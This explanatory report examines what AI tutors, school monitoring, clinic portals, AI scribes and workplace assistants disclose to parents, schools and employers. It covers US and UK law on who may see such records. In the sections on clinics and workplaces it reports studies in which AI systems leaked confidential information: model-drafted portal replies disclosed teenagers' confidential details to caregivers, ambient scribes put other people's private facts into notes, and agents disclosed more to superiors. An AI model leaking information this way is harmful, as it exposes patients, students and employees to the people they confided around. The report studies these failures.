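Parents want alerts too, but about a much wider range of conversations than the companies' alerts cover. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 US parents of children aged 6 to 18. Each parent read up to 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot, said whether each one was worrying, and explained how they would want to be told about it. The exchanges included a request for a cruel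 joke about a schoolmate, a question about lighting a fire unnoticed, and a child telling the chatbot "I love you".

Twenty of the parents wanted alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted to read full transcripts and 8 wanted summaries. The categories overlap, and parents often saw transcripts as something to consult after an alert. They wanted alerts when a child's question hinted at bad intentions, a far lower threshold than acute distress. A company that sent alerts on that basis might notify a parent about a bad-tempered joke.

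The child's age affected whether parents wanted transcripts more than the subject of the chat did. Parents of older children asked for them less often, and some expected to review chats less so that a teenager could seek help with something sensitive without fearing constant monitoring. Few parents raised the child's privacy as a concern in itself, and some said safety should come first.

These results need some caution because Driscoll and colleagues chose exchanges that had divided an earlier group of parents, and seeing a dozen of them in 45 minutes could make anyone more anxious. The invented children also had no specified family circumstances, and none of the exchanges concerned trouble between parents, so the interviews are little help in deciding whether a parent should read a child's account of that parent's own behaviour. Driscoll and colleagues propose privacy as the default. Parents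 who want more access would state why they need it and for how long, and the child would be told about any change.

Teachers seem to want less than SchoolAI offers them. The 27 middle school teachers who configured chatbots for Riahi and colleagues wanted a dashboard to show who was struggling and which step each student had reached. One said they would look first for a flag, to avoid checking every student. Others wanted summaries and the option to open a particular student's history when something was wrong. Another teacher warned that parents might object to teachers watching their children all the time. The teachers had used the tool for about an hour, without students, so they were describing what they expected to need.

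Some teachers have an educational reason to read everything a student writes to an AI. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* reported in November 2026 on Mike Kentz, a former teacher who proposes grading students' conversations with AI. Kentz limits a chat to about ten messages and works out the grading criteria with the students beforehand. A student who knows that a short chat is an assignment can write it as she would an essay. Grading such chats is easier to defend than grading or reading months of private questions, and a school could keep the two kinds of chat separate.

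Researchers have asked students less often, and the eight whom Ma and colleagues consulted were at university. Younger people have given their views on other kinds of monitoring. In *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews of parental control apps posted by children and teenagers, and 76% of the reviews gave the lowest possible rating. Many complained that the apps invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. However, people who post reviews are often the angriest users. Most of these apps also blocked things, which children would dislike even if nobody were reading their messages.

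### What school monitoring has caught and exposed

US schools have for years used software that looks for signs of danger in students' writing. Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, scans what students write and store on school accounts, and its staff review what the software flags before alerting the school. In 2025 the Associated Press and the Seattle Times reported that about 1,500 school districts were using Gaggle to monitor some 6 million students.

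Reporters who requested records from the school district in Vancouver, Washington, received nearly 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. Students had written about depression, heartbreak, bullying and eating disorders, and some of the documents came from role-play with AI chatbots. Anyone with a link could open the screenshots from Gaggle, the district's monitoring software, without a password. Gaggle later made such links expire. District staff defended the monitoring and said it had helped them reach students in serious trouble.

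That defence deserves weight, since preventing a single suicide would justify many embarrassing conversations. But it is hard to test, because no one knows what would have happened without the alert. A 2023 RAND review found little evidence about the benefits or harms of this kind of monitoring.

False alarms are easier to count than missed warnings. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. The Associated Press found that school officials had dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 that came from homework, even though Gaggle's reviewers had already looked at them. Lawrence had the opposite problem from the parents who received no warning from ChatGPT. A company that lowers its alert threshold to catch more children in danger will usually also flag more children who are safe.

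An accurate alert can also do harm by revealing something other than the risk it flags. The documents from Vancouver potentially outed at least six students to school officials, because the students had written about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, a self-harm alert led an unsupportive family to learn that a student was LGBTQ, and the school board later dropped the software. The Durham alert may have been justified as a warning about self-harm, but its recipients did not need to know that the student was LGBTQ to keep the student safe.

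Surveys suggest that such cases occur in more than two districts. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, reported that 29% of LGBTQ students said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, and that 44% of teachers knew of a student at their school whom the police had contacted because of it. Several students may have had the same classmate in mind, so the 29% figure doesn't measure the share of students the software has outed. The Center's surveys have also found that students write more guardedly when they know they are being monitored.

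### What a parent can demand from the school

In the United States, parents can use the law to see their child's education records even if the product doesn't show them. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) lets parents inspect these records at schools that receive federal education funds, and the school must comply within 45 days. The right passes to the student when she turns 18 or enters college. Until then, either parent can use it unless a court order or similar document says otherwise, so one of Maya's parents could read the log without the other's knowledge.

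An education record is one that directly relates to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. A chat log filed under Maya's name fairly clearly relates to her, but whether the school "maintains" it is more open to argument. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that classmates who grade each other's work are not maintaining records, and compared maintaining to keeping files in a records room or a permanent secure database. In 2009, a federal court in California relied on this in a case against the Tulare County Office of Education, and held that emails about a student became education records only once staff had placed them in his file.

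Neither case involved a chatbot. But a platform that stores each student's chats on the school's behalf, for teachers to search and review, looks much more like the secure database than like an email or a conversation in a corridor. A school could argue that tutoring chats are just as fleeting, but most schools would probably be wise to assume that these logs are records. A summary that the school keeps would be a record for the same reasons.

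The law exempts notes that a staff member keeps as a personal memory aid and shows to nobody except a temporary substitute. A teacher's private note about a tired student may fall under this exception, but a log that other staff can open does not. When the girl in Kansas typed about the divorce into a platform that educators monitor, she probably created a record that either parent could ask to read. If she had told Kemble-Mick aloud instead, the only written trace might have been a private note.

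FERPA also has limits that help Maya. It does not require a school to create records, so a parent who reads that she is tired has no right to make the AI write a new explanation. It also generally lets the school delete chats unless a parent's request to see them is pending, though state retention rules may be stricter. A school that deletes casual conversations after a week has much less to hand over. If the tutor had invented a cause for the missed work, Maya's parents could ask the school to correct the record as inaccurate or misleading, but Maya, at 15, could not exercise that right herself.

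Maya's teacher doesn't need her parents' permission to see the log, because the school may share records with staff who have what it considers a legitimate educational interest. Following up on missed work is an obvious example, but reading what Maya said about the teacher is much harder to justify that way. A school that wants to promise Maya confidentiality can restrict the teacher's access through its own policy, but that policy can't override her parents' rights under FERPA. FERPA normally wouldn't cover the same words typed into ChatGPT at home.

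### What a school counsellor would keep private

School counsellors face the same conflict and have a professional code for it. Under the American School Counselor Association's 2022 ethical standards, counsellors owe confidentiality primarily to the student, but should balance this against parents' legal rights and role as a guiding voice in their children's lives. Counsellors should explain the limits of confidentiality to students, and may have to break it when the law requires or to prevent serious and foreseeable harm.

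A counsellor following these standards would normally keep Maya's remarks about the quarrels private but encourage her to tell a parent how badly she is sleeping. The counsellor would probably ask why she is afraid of her teacher before deciding what to do, and might offer to help her change classes. The code leaves a lot to judgement, and it doesn't override FERPA or a state law that requires disclosure. But it does make someone responsible for weighing the student's wishes each time, whereas an algebra tutor that sends its transcripts to a dashboard discloses what she said before anyone has considered her wishes.

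A school could borrow from this practice by routing personal remarks to a counsellor, who would speak to Maya before telling anybody else. But this works only if the counsellor has time for the conversation, and in a place like Lawrence, most of the alerts would be false alarms.

### Telling parents about a child's gender identity

The hardest legal fight over what schools may keep from parents concerns students who live as a different gender at school. California prohibited schools from telling parents about this without the student's consent. Parents and teachers challenged the state's policies in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* and won a permanent injunction from a federal district court in December 2025. An appeals court suspended the injunction, but on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court partly lifted that suspension over the objections of three justices (SCOTUSblog, *Mirabelli v. Bonta*).

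In *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*, Keaveney (2026) reports that the parents said California was undermining their ability to raise their children in their religion and preventing them from directing their children's care. One couple had learned about their child's gender identity only after the child attempted suicide. California replied that some transgender students cannot safely come out to their abusive parents but still want to live openly at school.

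The Court thought the parents would probably win their religious freedom and parental rights claims. It objected that California's policy kept information even from parents who would never abuse their child. It also reasoned that parents have a right to direct a child's mental health care, and so need to know about symptoms of gender dysphoria at school even if the child does not consent.

Supporters of disclosure can say that schools that stay silent treat every parent as dangerous because a few are. Alliance Defending Freedom, which has represented parents in a similar case, argues that schools should treat parents as partners rather than obstacles. Opponents can reply that a school often doesn't know which parents are dangerous until it has told them, and a mistake harms the student. Keaveney points out that the Court did not say who decides which parents are abusive, or whether a student's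 own fear is enough.

The order is also preliminary, not a final ruling. The ACLU of Southern California's *Mirabelli SCOTUS Per Curiam Opinion FAQ* stresses this, and Justice Barrett, who voted with the majority, called it preliminary too. The Court acted without full briefing or oral argument, which was one of Justice Kagan's objections in dissent.

Seven weeks later the Court declined to hear *Foote v. Ludlow School Committee*, a Massachusetts case. The appeals court had upheld a school protocol under which staff used a student's chosen name and told the parents only with the student's consent. Religion Clause's *Certiorari Denied in Challenge to School Policy on Gender Transitioning Students* (2026) notes that these parents' objections were moral and scientific, not religious. The appeals court's decision stands in the states that court covers, though declining to hear a case does not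 mean the Supreme Court approved the result.

Other courts and officials have since begun to adjust. *Federal Appeals Court Revives Mother's Lawsuit Over School's Secret Sex Transition* (Coleman, 2026) reported in June that even the New York school district in that case accepted that *Mirabelli* partly undermined its earlier victory. The same month, *CA can't force schools to keep parents in dark about kids' gender* (Bilyk, 2026) reported that California could no longer enforce its law against telling parents. Individual districts may change their practices more slowly. Enney (2026), a trustee of one California district, complained in *Supreme Court ruling strengthens parental rights* that its board had voted 5–1 in October against updating its policies immediately. The board preferred to train staff further and wait for more guidance.

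An AI tutor would complicate these disputes. The California students had changed their names, pronouns or clothing at school, so staff already knew. A student who asks an AI tutor whether she might be transgender may have told no one, and may only be wondering. If a dashboard shows her question to staff, a parent can then accuse the school of concealing it. A school that never collects the information, or that keeps staff from browsing private chats, avoids part of the problem.

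*Mirabelli* does not decide whether Maya's parents may learn that the quarrels keep her awake. But the Court's reasoning about mental health care could extend beyond gender, and a parent's lawyer would surely try to apply it to a child who isn't sleeping. Maya's lawyer could answer that an ordinary bad month is not a medical condition, and that nobody has hidden a change in how she lives at school.

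### Who would decide in the United Kingdom

Under UK data protection law, the right to see personal data belongs to the person it concerns, whatever her age. A parent who asks to see a child's data does so on the child's behalf. Scottish law presumes that a child of 12 or over is mature enough to exercise the right herself. Elsewhere in the UK, she can do so if she understands the right well enough, as a 15-year-old usually will. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, advises organisations to deal directly with a child who can exercise the right, unless she authorises a parent to act for her or it is evidently in her best interests that a parent should.

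Parents in England have a separate right to a pupil's educational record at schools that local authorities maintain. This right does not cover academies, the state-funded schools outside local authority control that make up most of the country's secondary schools. At an academy, Maya's parent would ordinarily need her agreement to get the log, though the school could still decide to tell the parent something for the sake of Maya's welfare.

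Under the regulator's code on children's online services, a service that lets parents monitor a child should also give the child an obvious sign when they are being monitored. Meta's shared list of topics fits this idea well. The code does not cover every school system, but its rule would suit a tutor like Maya's, which could tell her while she was typing that her teacher can read the conversation.

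## What AI tools in clinics let parents learn about adolescent patients

Researchers have measured what parents learn from clinics far more thoroughly than what they learn from AI tutors. US hospitals have long shown patients and parents parts of the medical record through online portals, and since 2021 federal rules have pushed hospitals to release much more. But state laws let minors consent to some care on their own, so a clinic has to show parents most of a teenager's record and hide the rest. Several hospitals have counted how often this goes wrong.

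### Who may read a minor's record

Every US state has some form of minor consent law, which lets patients under 18 agree to certain care without a parent, usually for sexual and reproductive health, mental health or substance use. In California, patients can generally consent to all three from age 12. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal medical privacy law, a parent is ordinarily the child's "personal representative" and may see the child's record. A parent generally doesn't have that status for care the minor lawfully consented to alone. Even then, state law may let the parent see the record, and if state law doesn't address access, the clinician may decide.

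The rules under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 favour disclosure by forbidding "information blocking", which means interfering with people's access to electronic health information they are entitled to. Arvisais-Anhalt, Lau and colleagues (2022) explain the two most relevant exceptions in *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access*. A clinician may withhold information to prevent substantial harm, but not merely to keep a teenager's trust. A clinician may also withhold it if state privacy law requires this or the patient asks, but must not "improperly encourage" the patient to ask. A doctor who suspects that a 15-year-old would want something kept private may therefore hesitate to suggest that she ask.

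HIPAA and the Cures Act both defer to state minor consent laws, so those laws largely determine what a clinic can keep from parents. They protect certain kinds of care rather than everything a teenager says in private. If Maya's parent took her to a doctor about her sleep, her remark about the quarrels might have no special protection. She would have a better claim to confidentiality if she had sought counselling herself.

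Hospitals also read the same laws differently. For *Guiding Principles for Adolescent Web-Based Portal Access Policies*, Sisk, Antes and colleagues (2024) interviewed administrators from 58 US health systems with children's hospitals. Fifty-five let parents open a "proxy" account for a child's record. The minimum age for an adolescent account ranged from 10 to 16, and eight systems offered adolescents no account. Some administrators restricted what both parents and teenagers could see because this was easier to build and to defend. Others thought parents should see everything the law did not protect.

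English law starts from the patient's understanding instead. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), a mother challenged official guidance that allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. The House of Lords ruled against her. A child under 16 is "Gillick competent", and can consent to treatment, if she has enough intelligence and understanding to grasp fully what it involves. She can then normally expect confidentiality, although a doctor may break it to protect her from serious harm.

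Maya would probably do better under this test than under a list of protected services, because it would not matter whether lost sleep counts as mental health care. But the test is harder to automate, because somebody has to talk to a patient to judge what she understands. Software can apply an age rule, such as the one in the St Louis health system described in *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals* (Granberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025). Parents there lose proxy access by default when a child turns 12, and regain it only if the child and her doctor sign a form.

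### How one sentence escapes

Suppose Lena, a 15-year-old in California, sees a doctor about headaches. The doctor asks Lena's mother to wait outside, and Lena says she takes the contraceptive pill. The doctor can't leave this out of the record, because some contraceptive pills are dangerous for people with certain kinds of migraine.

Doctors should put an adolescent's confidential information in a separate note that parents can't open, but it may end up in the ordinary note instead. For *A Natural Language Processing Model to Identify Confidential Content*, Rabbani, Bedgood and colleagues (2023) had doctors trained in California's confidentiality laws read 1,200 ordinary notes about adolescents at one hospital network. They found confidential content in 21% of the notes, and in 22% of a later sample from May 2022. The network was still preparing to share these notes with parents, so these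 are the percentages of notes that would have exposed confidential content if released unchanged.

Software can also copy the sentence. When the same researchers audited one clinic, one doctor accounted for 29 of the 60 notes their program flagged. That doctor often used a phrase that automatically filled in the patient's tobacco history. A similar shortcut could paste Lena's medicines into every note about her, including one for a sprained ankle.

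Even if both notes are perfect, the pill will be on Lena's medication list. *Organizational Perspectives on Technical Capabilities and Barriers Related to Pediatric Data Sharing* (Bedgood, Kuelbs and colleagues, 2022) reports 2021 interviews with 13 California health care organisations about which sensitive items they could separate from the rest of a record. Twelve could create a sensitive type of note and 11 could separate laboratory results, but only six could separate diagnoses and other problems, two medications and one immunisations. Most of the 13 would have had to either show Lena's mother the pill or hide other medicines that she had good reason to know about.

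Some information reaches parents without going through the portal. If Lena is on her mother's insurance, the insurer may send her mother a statement listing the services it paid for, as *Confidential Communication*, an article on open records in psychiatry, points out. The Washington State Department of Health's *Seeing a Clinician* gives doctors a script for warning teenagers about portals and insurance statements. The warning is useful, but the doctor has to give it before the patient says anything.

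Hospitals used to avoid some of these problems by blocking all notes from a few departments, such as psychiatry and adolescent medicine. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Prevalence of Sensitive Terms in Clinical Notes Using Natural Language Processing Techniques* why this would no longer be enough. They searched 1.3 million notes that staff at an Ohio children's hospital wrote in 2019 for 781 terms related to substance use, mental health, reproductive health or trouble at home. At least one term appeared in 44% of notes from paediatric primary care. Not all of these notes were necessarily confidential, since the list included words such as "mood" and "conflict", and a statement that a patient does not drink would also count. Still, the result shows that sensitive subjects come up in ordinary appointments, where nobody would think to block the whole note.

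### Parents in the teenager's account

This filtering depends on Lena's mother using a proxy account. Many parents use the child's account instead, where they can read whatever the hospital shows the child. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* (Ip, Yang and colleagues, 2021) covers 3,429 accounts of patients aged 13 to 18 at three US children's hospitals. The researchers used a program to find messages that referred to the patient in the third person, used phrases such as "my daughter" or carried a guardian's name. Doctors also read the messages from 200 accounts at each hospital so that the researchers could correct for the program's mistakes. The researchers estimated that guardians had used 64% of the accounts at one hospital, 70% at another and 76% at the third.

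Ip and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound, because a parent can read an account without writing anything. That is right for the accounts they studied, but they studied only accounts that had sent at least one message, about a third of the total at two of the hospitals. Accounts run by parents may be more likely to send messages, so the share across all accounts could be lower.

Most of these parents were probably not spying. Fewer than a tenth of the accounts had a registered proxy account, and hospital staff sometimes give a parent the child's login by mistake. Some teenagers share their password willingly. The 2025 review *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* describes a Swedish survey of 218 portal users aged 15 to 19. Only 7% reported that someone had opened their record without consent, though 41% wanted to control who could open it. But a teenager who shared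 her password at 13 so that her mother could book appointments may not remember doing so when she asks about contraception at 15.

Some families have good reason to want a parent to see the record. Granberg and colleagues interviewed 51 parent-teenager pairs, and many parents of chronically ill children said they needed the test results, appointments and medication lists. One teenager with sickle cell disease agreed, warning that a child could get worse without the parents knowing. For these families, a portal that hides everything from parents is a medical risk. Nearly everyone interviewed also thought confidentiality mattered.

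### AI that looks for parents and for secrets

According to Healthcare IT News' *Stanford uses AI to navigate health information sharing with teens*, Stanford's children's hospital set up one automated monitor to find sensitive content in notes and another for teenagers' accounts. Researchers there have tested several methods.

In *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge whether a guardian had written each of 2,088 messages sent from teenagers' accounts. To identify confidential content, Rabbani, Bedgood and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the notes that doctors had marked. In *Evaluation of a Large Language Model to Identify Confidential Content*, Rabbani, Brown and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the same task with 300 notes. The table compares their errors with those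 of the earlier program that looked for phrases such as "my daughter".

| Method and task | What it missed | What it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, finding accounts that guardians use (Ip and colleagues) | 19–28% of those accounts | 3–9% of other accounts |
| GPT-4, finding messages that guardians wrote (Liang and colleagues) | 2% of those messages | 11–12% of teenagers' own messages |
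| Statistical classifier, finding confidential notes from 2022 (Rabbani, Bedgood and colleagues) | 47% of confidential notes | 9% of other notes |
| GPT-3.5, finding confidential notes (Rabbani, Brown and colleagues) | 3% of confidential notes | 82% of other notes |

GPT-3.5 missed few secrets, but it flagged 260 of the 300 notes. A hospital that withheld them all would over-refuse, which means withholding information from people entitled to it. GPT-3.5 was even worse at pointing to the confidential passages. Of the 306 excerpts the researchers checked, 87% contained something that was not in the note. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a current model would almost certainly quote more accurately, but that would not by itself enable it to identify which passages a state's law protects.

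The classifier made the opposite error and missed nearly half of the confidential notes, so a hospital could not safely release every note it did not flag. It is more useful for choosing which notes a doctor should check, because about 60% of the notes it flagged were confidential, compared with 22% of notes picked at random.

The GPT-4 result is the most encouraging of the four, though the messages came from one hospital and fewer than 200 accounts. The model wrongly attributed to guardians about 68 of the 588 messages that teenagers had written, so a hospital that locked accounts whenever it flagged a message would shut out some of the patients it meant to protect. A correct detection also comes late, since a mother who writes from Lena's account may already have read about the pill. The model also can't detect whether Lena had agreed to let her mother use the account.

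Clinics also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and these drafts can themselves leak confidential information. Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024) reports a test in which Gabriel Tse and colleagues, also at Stanford, had a model draft replies to 300 messages from the portals of patients aged 12 to 17. The model recognised 76% of the messages that parents or other caregivers had sent, and two of its drafts would have disclosed confidential information to a caregiver. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, but at that rate a hospital handling 3,000 such messages a week would get about 20 of these drafts. A clinician should catch them before they go out, but the mistake is easy to overlook because a reply can be medically correct and still be addressed to the wrong person.

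GPT-4 did much better in the test by Liang and colleagues, even when it also had to draft a reply. They had adjusted their instructions until the model made no mistakes on 20 practice messages, which may explain part of the difference. If so, a clinic would be wise to have the model identify the sender before it drafts anything.

### AI scribes

An ambient scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts a note for the clinician to correct. Clinicians who would otherwise choose what to include as they typed must instead notice and remove anything that doesn't belong in the draft.

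Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used AI scribes. Ten described notes that included irrelevant material, such as casual remarks about relatives. One man mentioned that his wife's leg hurt, and the scribe recorded her leg pain in his note. Seven doctors thought some patients held back because of the scribe. One patient did not want a sensitive matter recorded even after his doctor promised to delete it. The doctors described tools from late 2024, and the researchers did not interview patients.

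Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, measured a similar problem with six language models from the same period. They took transcripts of ten adult consultations and inserted a private fact about someone the patient knew, such as a friend's depression or a colleague's politics. They varied the fact and the relationship to make 420 transcripts. None of the facts was relevant to the patient's care, so none belonged in the note.

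Without a privacy instruction, between 7% and 36% of the notes included the private information, depending on the model and the format. Telling the model to include only what was relevant to the patient's care reduced this to between 2% and 33%. Having the model write the note first and then remove anything irrelevant to the patient's care worked better, leaving the information in 2–6% of notes. When the second instruction was only to "preserve privacy", 12–33% of notes included it. These rates are approximate because the automatic detector that counted the leaks missed some and flagged others that weren't there.

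The models broke the rule even though, when asked directly whether such information belonged in a patient's record, they answered correctly at least 83% of the time. The more effective edit also removed information that should have stayed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes, initially the most complete, contained 82% of the facts in the reference notes before the edit and 69% after.

Lena's case is harder than any of these because her sentence is about herself and matters to her treatment, so a scribe that perfectly followed the best of these instructions would keep it. To protect her, the scribe would have to take into account that her mother can read the ordinary note and that California law covers contraception, and then put the sentence somewhere else. Chim and colleagues did not test this, since all their patients were adults. AI scribes may also do worse with children in general. *Ambient Documentation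 Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review from April 2026, describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which AI-assisted notes matched those of human scribes for adults but were poorer for children.

Consent to the recording can also come at the wrong moment. Royal Children's Hospital's *AI Ambient Scribe*, a page for families, says staff will tell families about the scribe at the start of the appointment and that they can opt out. CPCMG's *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)*, from a US medical group, says clinicians ask for permission at the start of each visit, the system deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days, and families can request the final note through the portal. These precautions are reasonable for most visits, but Lena's mother is still in the room at the start of the visit, so Lena would have to object in front of her. The doctor could ask Lena again once they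 are alone, or switch the scribe off.

### When the parent's secret reaches the child

Parents confide in their children's doctors too, and the child may read what they said. Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues give the example of a parent who admits to struggling with a teenager's chronic illness. If the doctor writes this in the teenager's record, the teenager may find it in the patient portal. A mother might tell a paediatrician that she used drugs during pregnancy, and the other parent could read this in the baby's record. Lee and colleagues found that in records from the first year of life, terms about substance use and reproductive health were more common than those about mental health or the home. They attribute this mainly to the mother's history, which is still in the record when the child is old enough to read it.

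Genetic tests can reveal a secret that nobody confided, such as that the man who raised a child is not her biological father. *Integrating Genetic Information into the Electronic Health Record*, a 2025 paper, recommends keeping genetic results in a separate part of the record. A counsellor could then prepare the teenager for such a finding, or the teenager could choose not to know.

The same could happen to Maya's parents. If one of them tells her doctor privately that they are thinking of separating, the doctor has good reason to write it down, because it may explain why Maya is not sleeping. Maya might then read this in her medical record. The doctor would want to hide the parent's remark from Maya and Maya's remarks from her parents, but the organisations that Bedgood and colleagues interviewed reported difficulty setting different rules for a patient and her proxy.

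## What AI tools tell employers about employees

The school employs Maya's teacher and could learn about the teacher from software, much as the teacher learns about Maya. Suppose the teacher has panic attacks before lessons and has mentioned them to a wellbeing chatbot that the school pays for. The teacher has also written in a confidential staff survey that the head of department humiliates people in meetings. The teacher is an adult, so no parent can claim to decide what happens to this information. The teacher can read the terms of the chatbot and the survey, and can accept or refuse them.

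That consent is weaker than it looks, because the teacher needs the job. Refusing a recorded meeting may seem uncooperative, and refusing a free wellbeing tool may suggest that the teacher has something to hide. EU data protection law counts consent only if a person gives it freely, and European regulators doubt that employees usually can when their employer asks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which Budapest Bank had used AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and staff. Hungary's regulator told the bank to stop, and stressed that employees' interests must be weighed separately because employees are subordinates.

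People disagree about whether the teacher's employer should be allowed to ask at all, whereas in Maya's case they disagree about who may decide on her behalf.

### Summaries of meetings and messages

Workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise meetings, emails and chats, generally using only material that the person asking already has permission to open. The head of department therefore can't use one to read the teacher's private messages. But the head can ask which staff have sounded unhappy about the new timetable, and the assistant can search months of meeting transcripts for an answer. The head could already open those transcripts, but reading them all would have taken days, so hardly any manager would have done it.

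Agents of this kind also seem less careful when they report upwards. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that they disclosed more sensitive information to superiors than to subordinates.

Default settings can send a transcript to the wrong people even when the model makes no error. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that after Alex Bilzerian, an AI researcher, had a video call with investors, the transcription service Otter emailed him a transcript that included what the investors said to each other after he left. The same could happen at a school if the head and the personnel office stay on a call to discuss the teacher, or if staff talk about the head before the head joins.

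### Coaching and wellbeing chatbots

An AI coach might help a teacher rehearse a difficult conversation with the head. The coach is only useful to someone who admits weaknesses, and few employees want their employer to read about those. Providers therefore tend to promise that the employer will see totals and averages but not conversations.

In 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, examined a plug-in that reads the messages an employee sends in Slack or Microsoft Teams and estimates the employee's stress from them. Employers buy it from Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, but each employee chooses whether to switch it on, and the employer can't see individual results. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), employers could also request a weekly report on stress across the workforce, which Myndoor produced only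 if at least ten employees were using the plug-in. One company had received this report, and when the number of users there fell, the software stopped producing reports and blocked access to the old ones.

The regulator approved of keeping individual results from employers, and it found no violation so far because that one company could not identify anybody. But it warned Myndoor that the reports would probably break the law, because a future employer might work out whom the figures described, depending on the size and make-up of its staff. Myndoor must now prevent employers from learning anything from the data, even indirectly. PPC Land (2026) takes this to mean that the design must make employers' access technically impossible, and that a contract forbidding it would not be enough.

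The warning rested on the risk of identification and on Italian law, which forbids employers to collect information about staff that is irrelevant to their work. The regulator puts an employee's emotional state in that category.

### What an occupational physician tells the employer

The regulator also relied on a much older arrangement. In Italy, an occupational physician carries out health checks on staff, and the employer may not do so. The physician tells the employer only whether the employee is fit for the job, fit with restrictions, or temporarily or permanently unfit, and does not disclose the diagnosis. The regulator calls this separation of roles the main safeguard in the Italian rules.

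A physician who saw Maya's teacher might write "fit, but no early lessons until March". The school could change the timetable without knowing about the panic attacks.

An AI that followed this model would need a fixed list of things it may report, not just an instruction to be discreet. The employer would receive only a restriction and an end date, with no free text that might reveal the cause, and could not ask the AI follow-up questions. The employer would also need to keep the system employees talk to separate from any system managers can query. Maya's school could do the same by telling her teacher only "extra time until the end of term."

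But a physician examines the patient, signs the opinion and answers to a professional body for it. An AI that guesses from chat messages that the teacher is unfit has not examined the teacher, who would find a bare conclusion hard to contest. Using software to pass on a restriction that a physician has decided seems reasonable, and is much easier to defend than letting the software decide on one.

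### HR assistants that take complaints

Many employers use a chatbot to answer questions about leave, pay and policy, and it may also receive complaints. It would be wrong to promise employees secrecy, because an employee who reports harassment usually wants the employer to act, and US employers generally have to act once they know of it. Telling the HR assistant may well count as telling the employer, just as telling the tutor might count as telling Maya's school. If the chatbot filed a complaint in a log that nobody reads, the employee would get no help, and the employer might be liable for ignoring something that none of its managers had heard about.

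People also tend to tell chatbots more than they need to. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, and let some of them edit their answers afterwards. For one group, an AI highlighted names, times, places and affiliations and suggested vaguer wording. This significantly reduced the identifying details without making the answers less clear or relevant. People who edited without help sometimes added new disclosures. Participants felt about equally in control whichever version they used, so an employee's sense of control is a poor guide to how much they have disclosed.

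An HR assistant could offer a similar check before it files a complaint, but it should keep the names, because nobody can investigate a complaint without them. The teacher's complaint should include the head's name, the dates and the witnesses, but it could leave out the panic attacks if the teacher had mentioned them only in passing.

### The company lawyer's warning

Company lawyers who question staff about suspected wrongdoing have a standard way of explaining whom they work for, called an Upjohn warning after *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The drug company Upjohn had discovered that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials, and its lawyers questioned managers about the payments. The tax authorities demanded the answers, but the Supreme Court held that attorney–client privilege covered what employees had told the lawyers. Because the client was the company, it could give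 up the privilege and hand over an employee's words even if the employee objected.

Lawyers therefore now tell the employee at the outset that they represent the company, not the employee. They explain that the conversation is confidential, but that the company decides whether it stays that way and may tell others, including the government, what the employee said.

Courts have had to deal with employees who deny hearing this warning. In *United States v. Ruehle* (2009), Broadcom's former finance chief did not remember receiving one from the company's lawyers. The lawyers were dual agents because they had also represented him personally. The trial judge refused to let prosecutors use what he had told the lawyers, but an appeals court reversed because he had given the information for the company to pass on to its auditors.

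An HR assistant on this model would have to tell the teacher that it works for the school, say who will read the complaint, and warn that the school may show it to others, including the head of department. Timing the warning is harder for the assistant than for a lawyer, who knows when an interview is about to start. The teacher may open the assistant to ask about sick pay and mention the head ten messages later, so the assistant would have to repeat the warning when the subject changed. An employer can also undo the warning by giving the assistant a friendly name and a sympathetic script.

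As with Maya's tutor, a warning makes the arrangement honest but doesn't give the employee anyone else to talk to. An employee who refuses to speak to the company's lawyers may lose their job. An employer that uses such a warning should probably also refer the employee to someone it does not control, such as a union representative.

### Summaries of staff feedback

Viva Glint, Microsoft's staff survey product, shows managers results for groups of employees. Its version of Copilot, which is on by default, lets managers ask questions about the written comments. Microsoft suggests asking why employees are considering leaving, or requesting three comments from long-tenured employees. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Viva Glint* reproduces a Microsoft notice announcing AI summaries at the top of managers' reports, with no change to the existing confidentiality rules.

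Those rules are mostly minimum group sizes. According to Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*, by default managers see scores only for groups of at least five respondents and comments only for groups of at least ten. Employers can lower the score minimum to three. Microsoft has also described lowering the minimum for Copilot's summaries from ten responses to five so that managers of smaller teams could use them.

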